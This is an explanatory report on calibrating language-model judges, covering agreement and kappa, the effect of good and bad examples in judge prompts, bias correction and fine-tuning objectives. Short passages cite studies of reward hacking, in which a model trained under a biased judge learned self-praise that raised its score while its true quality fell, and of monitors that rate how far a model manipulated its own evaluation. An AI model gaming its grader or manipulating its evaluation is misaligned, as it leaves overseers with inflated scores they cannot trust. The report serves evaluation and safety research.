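# Calibrating language-model judges: good and bad examples in the prompt versus fine-tuning

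## What does it mean to calibrate a language-model judge?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. Researchers and developers use judges because human graders are slow and must be paid, and because older automatic metrics only count the words an output shares with a reference text, so they are little help in grading a medical answer that could be worded well in many ways. Because a judge stands in for people, its verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match what those people would have decided. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis in which fewer than 8% of the language-processing studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

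Calibrating a language-model judge means adjusting it so that its verdicts agree with human verdicts. Developers do this with a gold set, a collection of outputs that people have already graded. They can include some of these graded outputs in the judge's prompt as examples of good and bad work, or fine-tune the judge on them.

### What a judge reads and returns

A judge usually receives the task given to the graded model, the model's output, and a criterion, which is one standard the output has to meet. A list of criteria is called a rubric. Some judges also get a reference answer to compare the output with.

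The verdict can be a pass or a fail, a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, or a choice between two outputs. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), separates judging one output alone from comparing several. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, uses the labels MET and UNMET for pass and fail, and also allows the verdict that a criterion cannot be assessed.

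The judging format affects which biases distort the result. A judge that is equally generous to all outputs will still pick the better of two, because its generosity raises both equally. But the same generosity makes its scores too high and can lead it to pass outputs that should fail.

### Where a biased judge does damage

When a language model judges answers on a benchmark, the reported score is the share it marks correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the judge's errors bias that score. Wrongly accepted answers inflate the scores of weak models, which give many wrong answers, and wrongly rejected answers lower the scores of strong ones. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it. A user who knows the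 error rates can correct the score, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for two models can rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence.

Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, gets a score for each, and shifts toward whatever scored well. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubrics under five different judges. Its score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The choice of judge therefore changed the final score by up to about as much as the smallest gain from training. Under one judge, the answers grew so long that 97% reached a 4,000-character cap, compared with about 4% for the untrained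 model.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They tracked the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after ordinary training and 42.8 with no training.

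In safety monitoring, a judge scores a model for bad behaviour and flags any score above a threshold. The judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) use a scale of 0 to 10 to rate how far a model manipulated its own evaluation. Each judge used a different part of that scale, so the researchers set the threshold separately for every judge and every training environment. A threshold carried over from one judge to another could miss real manipulation or flag honest work.

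### Two meanings of the word

The literature on language-model judges uses "calibration" in two senses. It can mean that a judge's scores match human judgments or, in the older technical sense, that its confidence matches how often it is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two in one passage. In the older sense, a well-calibrated judge is right on nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this sense when it describes a judge as overconfident.

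A judge can have perfectly calibrated confidence and still be a poor substitute for a human grader. This happens, for example, if it is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 60% to every verdict. This report is mainly about agreement with a human standard, which is what "calibration" means here unless otherwise noted.

### Agreement, offset and kappa

Suppose people and a judge grade the same 100 answers, pass or fail. People accept 60, the judge accepts 80, and both accept 55. The judge therefore accepts 25 answers that people reject and rejects 5 that people accept, and both reject the remaining 15.

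| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| People reject | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of answers on which the verdicts match, here 55 + 15, or 70%. The 25 answers that only the judge accepted are false accepts, and the 5 that only people accepted are false rejects. The offset is the judge's average verdict minus the human average, here 80 − 60, or +20 points. It also equals the false accepts minus the false rejects, so a judge with fifteen of each would have an offset of zero and still be wrong on thirty answers.

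Seventy percent sounds respectable until one asks how much of it luck would deliver. A judge that handed out its 80 passes at random would match a human pass 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time and a human fail 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, so chance agreement is 56%. Kappa measures how far the judge got from there toward perfection:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.32

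A judge that passed everything would agree with people on 60 of the 100 answers and have a kappa of zero. Pairs of human experts checking answers against a reference had an average kappa of 0.801 in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), which gives a sense of what is attainable. Experts would agree less on a vaguer criterion.

The judge's error rates matter as well as the counts, because they affect how much improvement a benchmark measures. The judge in the table accepts 25 of the 40 bad answers, or 62.5%, and 55 of the 60 good ones, or 92%. If it grades a better model, with 80 good answers in 100, and these rates hold, it will accept about 73 of the good answers and 12 or 13 of the bad ones, about 86 in all. The measured score will rise by only 6 points, from 80 to 86, although the true improvement is 20 points.

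When judges score on a scale, many researchers report correlation, which can be high even if the judge's scores are offset. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that always scores 0.3 points below the experts on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with them could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 judges they tested, 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of those reached human-level agreement. For long scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives a four-level error a larger penalty than a one-level error.

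### How judges go wrong

The judge in the table is lenient, and leniency is common. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a computer-using agent finished its task. False accepts outnumbered false rejects three to one, mostly because judges passed incomplete work. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on short science answers built so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. The judge marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing.

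Accuracy alone does not reveal the direction of the errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten current models mark answers to hard exam questions, in 60 configurations whose accuracy all fell between 92.7% and 98.3%. On the questions where nearly every configuration agreed, the few mistakes of GPT-5.5 were all false rejects and those of Gemini 3.7 Flash were all false accepts. (Another Gemini model had written the answers, so some favouritism may be involved.)

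Other judges misuse the scale. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to rate customer-service replies from 1 to 5. Qwen models gave mostly 1s and 2s for bias and toxicity, while the human raters gave mostly 4s and 5s for toxicity. A Llama model partly reversed the toxicity scale, an easy mistake because 5 means no toxicity. Its agreement with the raters was −0.539 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, which is worse than random. Reversing its scores raised the agreement to 0.391.

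A subtler fault appears when the human raters follow a convention that the criterion doesn't state. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with trained raters on essays by school-age learners of English. Level 3 for grammar read "Some errors in grammar and usage." The raters had learned to decide how many errors counted as "some" by comparison with other learners, but the judges had only that sentence. Across all the essay criteria, five judges matched the human level exactly on 13% to 30% of verdicts, and nearly all their misses were too low. Adding one level to every score raised the matches to between 47% and 60%, compared with 51% between two human raters. The researchers chose the size of the shift on the same essays, which inflates the result. Still, one of the judges already ranked the essays about as well as a single human rater;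 its scores were just too low.

However, a fixed shift that works on one dataset does not reliably work on another. Rao and Callison-Burch also had judges rate how engaging chatbot replies were in two collections of dialogue, using identical wording for both. Adding a level brought the judges much closer to the raters on one collection and moved them further away on the other, probably because each group of raters graded replies relative to the others they saw. This explanation is tentative because the researchers arrived at it after seeing the errors. One judge, Perplexity's Decider, came within half a point of the essay raters without any shift or example, and nothing known about its training explains why.

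A judge can learn a scoring convention from labels only if the raters share it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one Thai bar-exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. All three thought its conclusions were correct, but they disagreed about whether omitting a legal section number was decisive. An average of their scores would not represent any of their views.

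Leniency, bunching, inversion and missing conventions are all faults in how a judge turns its assessment of an output into a verdict. A judge that cannot distinguish good work from bad has a different problem. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to models that oversee other models, separates these problems by measuring sensitivity (how well the overseer distinguishes flawed work from sound) apart from how readily it rejects work. Raising the pass mark removes many false accepts and adds few false rejects if the judge's internal ranking puts most good answers above most bad ones, but adds about as many false rejects as it removes false accepts if the two groups are thoroughly mixed.

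A judge's lack of ability tends to show when it has to solve the problem itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), removing the official answer meant the judges had to work it out themselves, and their grades drifted from their earlier consensus. Giving one judge more reasoning effort reduced the drift from 0.143 to 0.114, whereas effort had hardly mattered when the answer was provided. A few graded examples are unlikely to give a judge the knowledge it needs to solve such problems.

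Some biases fall in between, because the judge responds to something real but irrelevant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five judges from 2026 and found that the preference for whichever output comes first had almost disappeared, but all five still favoured longer answers.

### One label, two uses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which token it is likely to produce next. Training changes these weights or fits a small set of extra numbers alongside them, while prompting changes only the tokens the model is given.

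A prompted judge receives labelled outputs as part of its instructions. The invented example below follows the pattern of RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to college chemistry questions that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test their toolkit.

```
Question:  Why is sodium's second ionization energy so much
           higher than its first?
Criterion: The answer states that the second electron comes
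           from an inner shell.
Answer:    After losing one electron the atom is positive, so
           it holds the remaining electrons more tightly.
Verdict:   UNMET
```

This is a near miss, a bad example that looks acceptable because what the student wrote is true and only the required point is missing. The developer puts it in the prompt, perhaps with several others, followed by a new answer with a blank verdict line for the judge to fill in. Examples take up room in the context window. RiceChem answers average about 120 words, so a hundred of them come to about 12,000 words, not counting questions or criteria. The judge also has to process the examples again with each new answer, unless the provider stores the repeated part.

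For a trained judge the same label becomes a record with an input and a target.

```
{"input":  "Question: Why is sodium's ... Criterion: The answer
            states ... Answer: After losing one electron ...",
 "target": "UNMET"}
```

For each record, the training program runs the judge on the input, checks how much probability it gave to the target, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Janusko and colleagues used such records, with the rounded average human score as the target, but their method, soft prompt tuning, keeps the weights frozen and changes only a few added vectors. After training, the developer can leave the records out of the prompt because their effect is now in the trained weights or vectors.

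## How do good and bad examples in a prompt change a judge's verdicts?

A judge prompt with one good and one bad example could look like this. The bad one is the near miss about sodium from the previous section.

```
Decide whether the answer meets the criterion.
Reply MET or UNMET.

Question:  Why is sodium's second ionization energy so much
           higher than its first?
Criterion: The answer states that the second electron comes
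           from an inner shell.

Answer:    The first electron is alone in the outer shell. The
           next has to come out of the full shell underneath.
Verdict:   MET

Answer:    After losing one electron the atom is positive, so
           it holds the remaining electrons more tightly.
Verdict:   UNMET

Answer:    Once sodium has lost one electron it is arranged
           like neon, which is very stable.
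Verdict:
```

### What the examples convey

Most obviously, the examples show the judge what format to use. A judge whose prompt contains two one-word verdicts is very likely to reply with one word, which a program can read. Current models usually get the format right from the instruction alone.

The examples also clarify what the criterion requires. The good example never uses the word "inner", so a paraphrase evidently counts. The near miss shows that correct chemistry is not enough. Neither example settles whether the answer about neon should pass, since neon's arrangement implies a full inner shell but the student never says that the second electron comes from it. A developer who wants the judge to reject such answers would have to add one to the prompt as a bad example or reword the criterion.

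The examples also suggest how often to expect each verdict, an expectation called a prior. One MET and one UNMET suggest even odds, while four METs suggest that most answers pass, even if the developer picked them only because they were clear. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) cites earlier work on ordinary classification in which the mix of labels among the examples influenced a model more than whether the examples were correct.

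### The verdict as a sum

A yes/no judge assigns a probability to each of the two words and returns the likelier one. The logit is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is positive when "yes" is ahead. As an approximation, it has two parts:

logit = ln( P(yes) / P(no) ) = s(x) + b(C)

Here s(x) is the evidence the judge finds in the output x, and b(C) is a bias from the prompt C that is the same for every output.

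Suppose a judge treated its examples as a random sample of verdicts. Three accepted examples and one rejected one would give odds of 3 to 1 and a bias of ln 3, or about 1.1. The reverse mix would give −1.1, and a balanced set would give zero. With the balanced set, an answer with s = −0.5 has a 38% chance of "yes", so the judge rejects it. A bias of 1.1 raises that chance to 65%, and the judge accepts it. For an answer with s = −4, the same bias raises the chance to only 5%, so the judge still rejects it. The bias therefore changes verdicts only for answers near the acceptance threshold, and its effect on the acceptance rate depends on how many answers are near that threshold.

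The formula is a simplification because examples can also change s(x), for instance by showing that a paraphrase counts. But if they mainly changed the bias, adding them would make a judge stricter or more lenient but no better at distinguishing good outputs from bad.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of how examples affect verdicts. It asked four models whether chatbot answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared their verdicts with expert labels. The judges first had only written instructions, then also received two acceptable answers and two violations, one clear and one borderline of each, in alternating order.

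The table shows the results before and after. Its last column is d′, the usual measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, calculated here from the published counts. It is the number of standard deviations between the average violation and the average acceptable answer on the judge's internal scale.

| Judge | Violations caught | Acceptable answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 2.5 → 2.5 |
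| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| Fanar | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 1.7 → 1.8 |

Sensitivity hardly changed for any judge. Fanar, a Qatari model that had missed three violations in four, caught many more once it had examples, but it also flagged three times as many acceptable answers. Raad and colleagues likewise conclude that the examples mainly adjusted strictness. (Fanar's safety filter blocked about a third of the requests, so its figures cover fewer answers.)

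The same shift appeared on 711 answers that the experts had called partly acceptable, which the judges still had to either pass or fail. Fanar passed 91% of these without examples and 76% with them. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest judge, went from 38% to 41%. Four examples reduced the differences between the four judges, but large differences remained, and the judges' order from lenient to strict did not change.

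### When most of the examples are good

Developers tend to illustrate a standard with good work, so their prompts often contain more accepted examples than rejected ones. Ahmad and colleagues tested how this imbalance affects a judge. A small video model answered questions about short clips, and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. One version of the prompt had one accepted example and three rejected ones, two had two of each, and one had three accepted and one rejected.

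Two people labelled the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% and 86% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. The table compares the judge's acceptance rate with that human consensus.

| Accepted examples in the prompt | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 50% (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 75% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

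With the 75% set, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. With every other set, it was within 2.5 points of theirs. The extra acceptances were mostly mistakes. On NExT-QA, the judge made 66 false accepts and 7 false rejects with the 75% set, compared with 33 and 30 with the 25% set.

Even with balanced examples, the judge agreed with the human consensus much less than the two people agreed with each other. Its kappa with the consensus was between 0.17 and 0.36 across all conditions, while the two people had a kappa of about 0.69. With balanced examples, it made many false accepts and many false rejects, which happened to cancel out.

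The lack of a drop in acceptance with the 25% set is harder to explain. If the prompt only added a bias, three rejected examples should have lowered acceptance, unless few answers were just above the acceptance threshold. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward "yes", so accepted examples reinforce the lean while rejected ones first have to cancel it. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did, which a strong lean would not produce. The researchers did not record the logits that could test their explanation.

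The design was also limited to one judge, a small model from 2024, and one skewed set in each direction. The researchers used the same sets for both collections of questions, so the second result is not an independent replication. The 75% set also had a different mix of question types, with two questions about the order of events instead of the usual one. The researchers argue that this could not cause a 20- to 30-point jump because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. But they measured that difference on the questions the judge graded, so it does not show how strongly an example of each type affects the judge. Testing a skewed set with the usual mix would show whether the different mix caused the jump.

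Runs with a single example provide some support. Acceptance was 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when that example was an accepted answer, and one of the sets behind this result had the usual mix. But these runs were very unstable. Across five draws of one example, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%, a spread of 18 points. The judge did not cause all of that spread, because the video model was given the same examples and changed its answers in response. With four examples, the spread fell to 4 points on NExT-QA and 2 on MSVD-QA, excluding the 75% set.

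A developer who tests only one draw of examples can easily mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. The video model scored 16 points higher with the first draw than with no example, but the average gain over five draws was 6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Subtracting the bias

If the prompt adds the same bias to every verdict, a developer could measure the bias and subtract it. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this without additional labelled data. They had found that GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and towards words that were common in its training data. Their method, contextual calibration, keeps the examples but replaces the item to classify with an input that contains no evidence, such as "N/A". Any preference for one label must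 then come from the prompt. The method adjusts the model's output so that all labels are equally likely for "N/A", and applies the same adjustment to real inputs.

For a yes/no judge, contextual calibration amounts to subtracting the logit for "N/A" from the logit for each answer. Suppose the judge gives "N/A" a 70% chance of "yes". The estimated bias is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. An answer with a 60% chance of "yes" has a logit of 0.41, which becomes −0.44 after the subtraction. Its chance falls to 39%, and the judge now rejects it. On a range of tasks, this method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points and made the results depend less on the choice of examples.

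Contextual calibration assumes that a content-free input deserves equal probabilities, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. This is reasonable for sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but doubtful for a judge, because "N/A" is a bad answer to almost any question. A competent judge might give it a 2% chance of passing. The method would treat this as a bias of −3.9 in the log-odds and add 3.9 to the log-odds of every answer, so an answer with a 10% chance of passing would end up with an 84% chance.

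A judge that compares answers with a reference could have the opposite problem. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this in entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. When both texts are "N/A", the model leans toward "yes" only because they are identical.

Another version replaces "N/A" with random words. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) draws the words from the unlabelled texts the model will classify, makes each string as long as an average text, and averages the model's label probabilities over many strings. This captures biases from the field's vocabulary. But a string of random words is also a bad answer, and *Batch Calibration* found that random strings can still skew the estimate when the prompt contains examples.

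All these corrections also need the probabilities of the verdict words, and most assume that each verdict is a single token. Ahmad and colleagues expect the corrections to remove much of the inflation in their experiment but did not test them. A developer with a gold set can check for inflation more directly by comparing the judge's acceptance rate with the human rate on the same outputs.

### How much examples help

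Measured gains from examples are modest. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), Khomiakov and Frellsen gave three models 0, 5, 10 or 20 examples and averaged their scores over many datasets.

| Model | 0 examples | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.483 | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.412 | 0.435 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.486 | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.515 |

Twenty examples added 3 to 4 points, and more than half of each gain came from the first five. Most of the study's benchmark consists of data tables, such as flower measurements and medical records, and the models it calls judges predict a label for each row. Examples may matter more for these tables than for grading written work, because an instruction can hardly convey how petal length relates to species, or they may matter less, because graders of written work often follow unstated conventions that only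 examples can show.

The judging experiments by Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the benefit depends on how debatable the standard is. They gave ten models prompts of three lengths, from a bare instruction to a long prompt with scoring principles and more examples. Chance-corrected agreement with human raters on the sentiment of sentences was 0.96 at every length. For toxicity, on which the raters agreed less with each other, it rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Much of that gain came from ratings on a scale of −3 to 3, which the models misused when the prompt was short.

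The longer prompts also made the judges stricter when they marked exam answers. False accepts made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the bare instruction and 52.4% with the longest prompt, while accuracy barely changed. The longer prompts had both more examples and more detailed instructions, so we can't tell from this experiment which made the judges stricter. The result does fit the human-rights experiment, where the threshold moved but sensitivity stayed about the same. In one direct comparison of prompting and training, discussed later, examples barely helped until the researchers also corrected the judge's scores.

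Long context windows raised the hope that hundreds of examples would work where a handful had not. In an early test, *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024), Song, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it graded the same answers again. The researchers then added up to 128 examples, each with a rating and a written reason that GPT-4o had produced earlier. Two runs agreed more often as the number of these examples grew. Adding questions and answers without ratings or reasons had almost no effect.

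This is weak evidence that many examples improve a judge. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the ratings in the examples, so the prompt could only make the model more consistent with how it already rates, even where those ratings are wrong. Song and colleagues also measured quality without human labels. They asked GPT-4o to compare the explanations it had written with and without examples, and it preferred those written with examples.

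### A reference answer or a clearer criterion

If an example mainly shows where the line between good and bad answers lies, a bad example might help a lenient judge more than a good example would. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, compared the two on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge has to find the best of four answers to each question. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. It was right only if the best answer scored higher than every other answer, so a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

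Before each judgment, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a reference, which was an answer to a different question and its score. They also tried replacing the reference with one sentence about what mattered for that type of question. For mathematics, the sentence was an instruction to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. The table gives the share of questions the judge got right, first with one score per answer and then with the average of eight scores.

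| Added to the prompt | One score | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Known-good reference | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Known-bad reference | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Reference from another type of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The known-bad reference did best among the references, but each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so its lead over the known-good one could be due to chance. When eight scores per answer were averaged, the benefit of any reference disappeared. Averaging works largely by breaking ties, and the share of questions ending in a tie fell from 20.4% with one score per answer to 4.5% with eight. References apparently reduced some of the same noise, so they added little once averaging had removed it.

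The one-sentence criterion still added 2 points after averaging. With single scores, its largest gain was in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 61% to 73%. The standard prompt had listed qualities such as creativity and depth for the judge to consider, which do not make a proof correct. Adding a known-bad reference to the criterion brought no further improvement. A single score with the criterion cost about 1.1 times as much as one without it, while eight scores cost 5 times as much.

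This experiment could not show whether a bad example makes the judge stricter overall, because the judge ranked four answers and being stricter toward all four would not change their order. The references' scores also came from GPT-5.4 itself, so they contained no information about human standards. A bad example with a human label might still help a lenient judge that passes or fails single outputs, as the four examples helped Fanar.

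### Order, similarity and pairs

Changing the order of the examples can change their effect. Models can be pulled toward the last labels in the prompt, which *Calibrate Before Use* calls recency bias. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), reordering the examples for Gemini Pro and Flash changed at most 0.5% of results on school mathematics but 32% to 54% on a programming benchmark. The proposed explanation is that a mathematics problem has one right answer, while many different programs can solve the same task. Verdicts on clear cases are probably stable, like the mathematics results, and verdicts on borderline cases may be much less so. This is a guess, because neither benchmark involved judging.

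Alternating good and bad examples at least keeps the prompt from ending with several examples of the same verdict. A developer can also have the judge grade part of the gold set with the examples in several different orders and count how many verdicts change.

Another option is to pick new examples for each output by searching the gold set for similar ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* cites work in which this improved results. In judging, however, it makes the share of good examples vary from output to output. If an output resembles ten accepted answers, the prompt will contain ten accepted answers and strongly bias the judge toward "yes", even if the output lacks the one point that made those answers acceptable. Taking equal numbers of the most similar good and bad examples would avoid this.

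Examples can also teach the wrong feature. The same work reports that models may learn from examples to associate a label with text length. If all the accepted examples are long and all the rejected ones are short, the prompt doesn't show whether length or quality decided the verdicts, and many judges already favour long answers.

Pairing is one way to remove such accidental differences. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024), Gao and Das showed a model a preferred and a less preferred answer to the same question. In one version, they also asked it to analyze how the two differed before writing its own answer. The pairs came from highly and poorly rated replies on cooking and general-question forums. On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT's answers beat the ones it wrote without examples about 64% of the time when it saw two ordinary examples, and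 76% of the time when it saw pairs and wrote the analysis. Using only the pairs often worked better than using only the analysis. Choosing examples by similarity made no significant difference.

Gao and Das were improving written answers, so their comparison does not show that pairs improve a judge. They also used GPT-4 as a judge with good and bad examples in its prompt. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 on one forum and 0.58 on the other, but they report no version without examples. Pairs still suit judging well. The pair of chemistry examples at the start of this section share a question and are about equally long, so the missing inner shell is the most visible difference.

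### When correct examples hurt

An example with the right verdict can still make a model perform worse. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* with a task that is easy for models, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Their prompts contained 32 examples. They reversed the meaning of some, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in front of praise, and changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct.

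With all 32 examples edited, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. When Qiu and colleagues replaced examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy fell only slightly, so the edited reviews must have done more than distract the model. They think the model learned to reverse the apparent sentiment and did so even for reviews that needed no reversal.

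The damage depended on the model and on how many ordinary examples remained. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were almost unaffected. Llama 3.1 8B still reached 96.9% with half of the 32 examples edited and 88.6% with 28 edited. The position of the edited examples also mattered. Llama 2 7B did worst when they came last, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first.

Near misses could cause a similar problem in a judge. They are useful because they show exactly what separates a good answer from a bad one, but they are all wrong answers that look right. A small judge that sees no other kind of bad example might become biased against every answer that looks right. No one has tested this directly, but the results on film reviews suggest that a few ordinary examples would greatly reduce the risk and that the strongest models face little of it. A later section covers judges with the opposite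 problem, which hardly respond to their context at all.

### Putting a set together

The best-supported step is to state in a sentence what distinguishes good answers from bad ones before adding any examples. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, that sentence helped more than any scored reference and cost almost nothing. Examples are for what the sentence leaves unclear, such as how many errors count as "some" or whether an answer may imply a required point without stating it.

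Equal numbers of good and bad examples are a sensible default. The evidence that a surplus of good examples inflates acceptance comes from one small judge, but balancing the set takes little effort if bad examples are available. Finding them can be difficult, and a later section deals with that. If people accept 90% of a model's outputs, making 90% of the examples good might help the judge with borderline cases. But it would also lead the judge to pass too much if the model later got worse, and judges often have to detect that kind of decline.

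The examples should include a clear case and a borderline case for each verdict, as in the human-rights experiment. Good and bad examples should be similar in length, topic and style, and come from the kind of output the judge will grade. Four to ten examples are a reasonable start, because most of the measured gain came from the first five.

Even a carefully built set of examples can perform well or badly by chance. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the average and spread of results over at least four draws of examples, along with the result for a prompt without examples. The developer should test each prompt on labelled outputs that do not appear in any of the prompts, and check both the judge's accuracy and how its acceptance rate compares with the human one. If the spread between draws is larger than the gain over the prompt without examples, the developer has no good reason yet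 to prefer any of the sets.

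## How is a judge fine-tuned, and what does training change?

Fine-tuning can use thousands of labelled outputs, while a prompt usually holds a few dozen at most. But the developer needs access to the model's weights to fine-tune it.

### From graded outputs to a trained judge

A developer first collects outputs like the ones the judge will grade, then has them labelled. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) took 105,000 questions from public collections, gathered answers from 11 open models and paired the answers at random. GPT-4 scored each pair and gave reasons, at a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments. Human labels would have cost far more, but a judge trained on GPT-4's judgments learns GPT-4's standard, including its mistakes.

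The developer next chooses what the judge should return. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared a label from a classification layer, a verdict word, and a verdict word followed by a one-sentence reason, using small models that classify user prompts as safe or unsafe. The first two formats did about equally well. Adding the reason raised accuracy by 4.0 points over the verdict word alone, while adding a sentence of the same length with no content did not raise it. Because the verdict comes first, the developer can stop the judge before it writes the reason and still keep the gain.

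The developer then splits the labelled outputs into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set used for neither purpose. Leaks between the sets are easy to miss. In the public safety dataset that Alderete and colleagues used, 219 of the 1,964 test items shared a prompt with the training set, 34 of them with a different label. Randomly splitting student answers creates the same problem, because answers to one question end up in both the training and test sets. If the judge will have to grade new questions, all the answers to each test question should be kept out of the other two sets.

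Label balance matters in fine-tuning, as it does in a prompt. A file of repeated items raised the share of unsafe prompts in that training set to 59.1%, compared with 52.8% in the test set, and the trained models flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Alderete and colleagues suggest that the imbalance contributed, but it can hardly be the main cause. A shift of that size would raise a 50% probability of "unsafe" to only about 56% (an increase of about 0.26 in log-odds).

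### Four training objectives

Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as the judge's verdicts depart from the labels. The simplest loss treats the verdict as the next token to predict:

loss = −ln P(correct verdict | input)

If the judge gives UNMET a 20% chance on the near miss about sodium, the loss is 1.61. At 90%, it is 0.11. When the target has several tokens, their losses are added together. Developers use this loss when the judge should keep answering in words. *Shieldstral* (2026), a safety judge, is trained with the ordinary next-token loss, but in use it compares only the values for "yes" and "no" and converts the difference into a probability.

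A classification head replaces the model's vocabulary output with a new layer that produces a single number z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns z into a probability of passing, and the loss is binary cross-entropy, with y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail:

loss = −[ y ln σ(z) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(z)) ]

This suits pass/fail screening of large volumes, because the judge returns a probability in one step and writes nothing.

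When the labels are choices between two outputs, the usual objective is the Bradley-Terry loss. The judge gives each output a score r, and a is the output people preferred:

loss = −ln σ( r(a) − r(b) )

Adding two points to every score leaves this loss unchanged. The judge therefore learns how people rank outputs but not where they set the pass mark. A developer who needs pass-or-fail verdicts has to fit a threshold on other labels.

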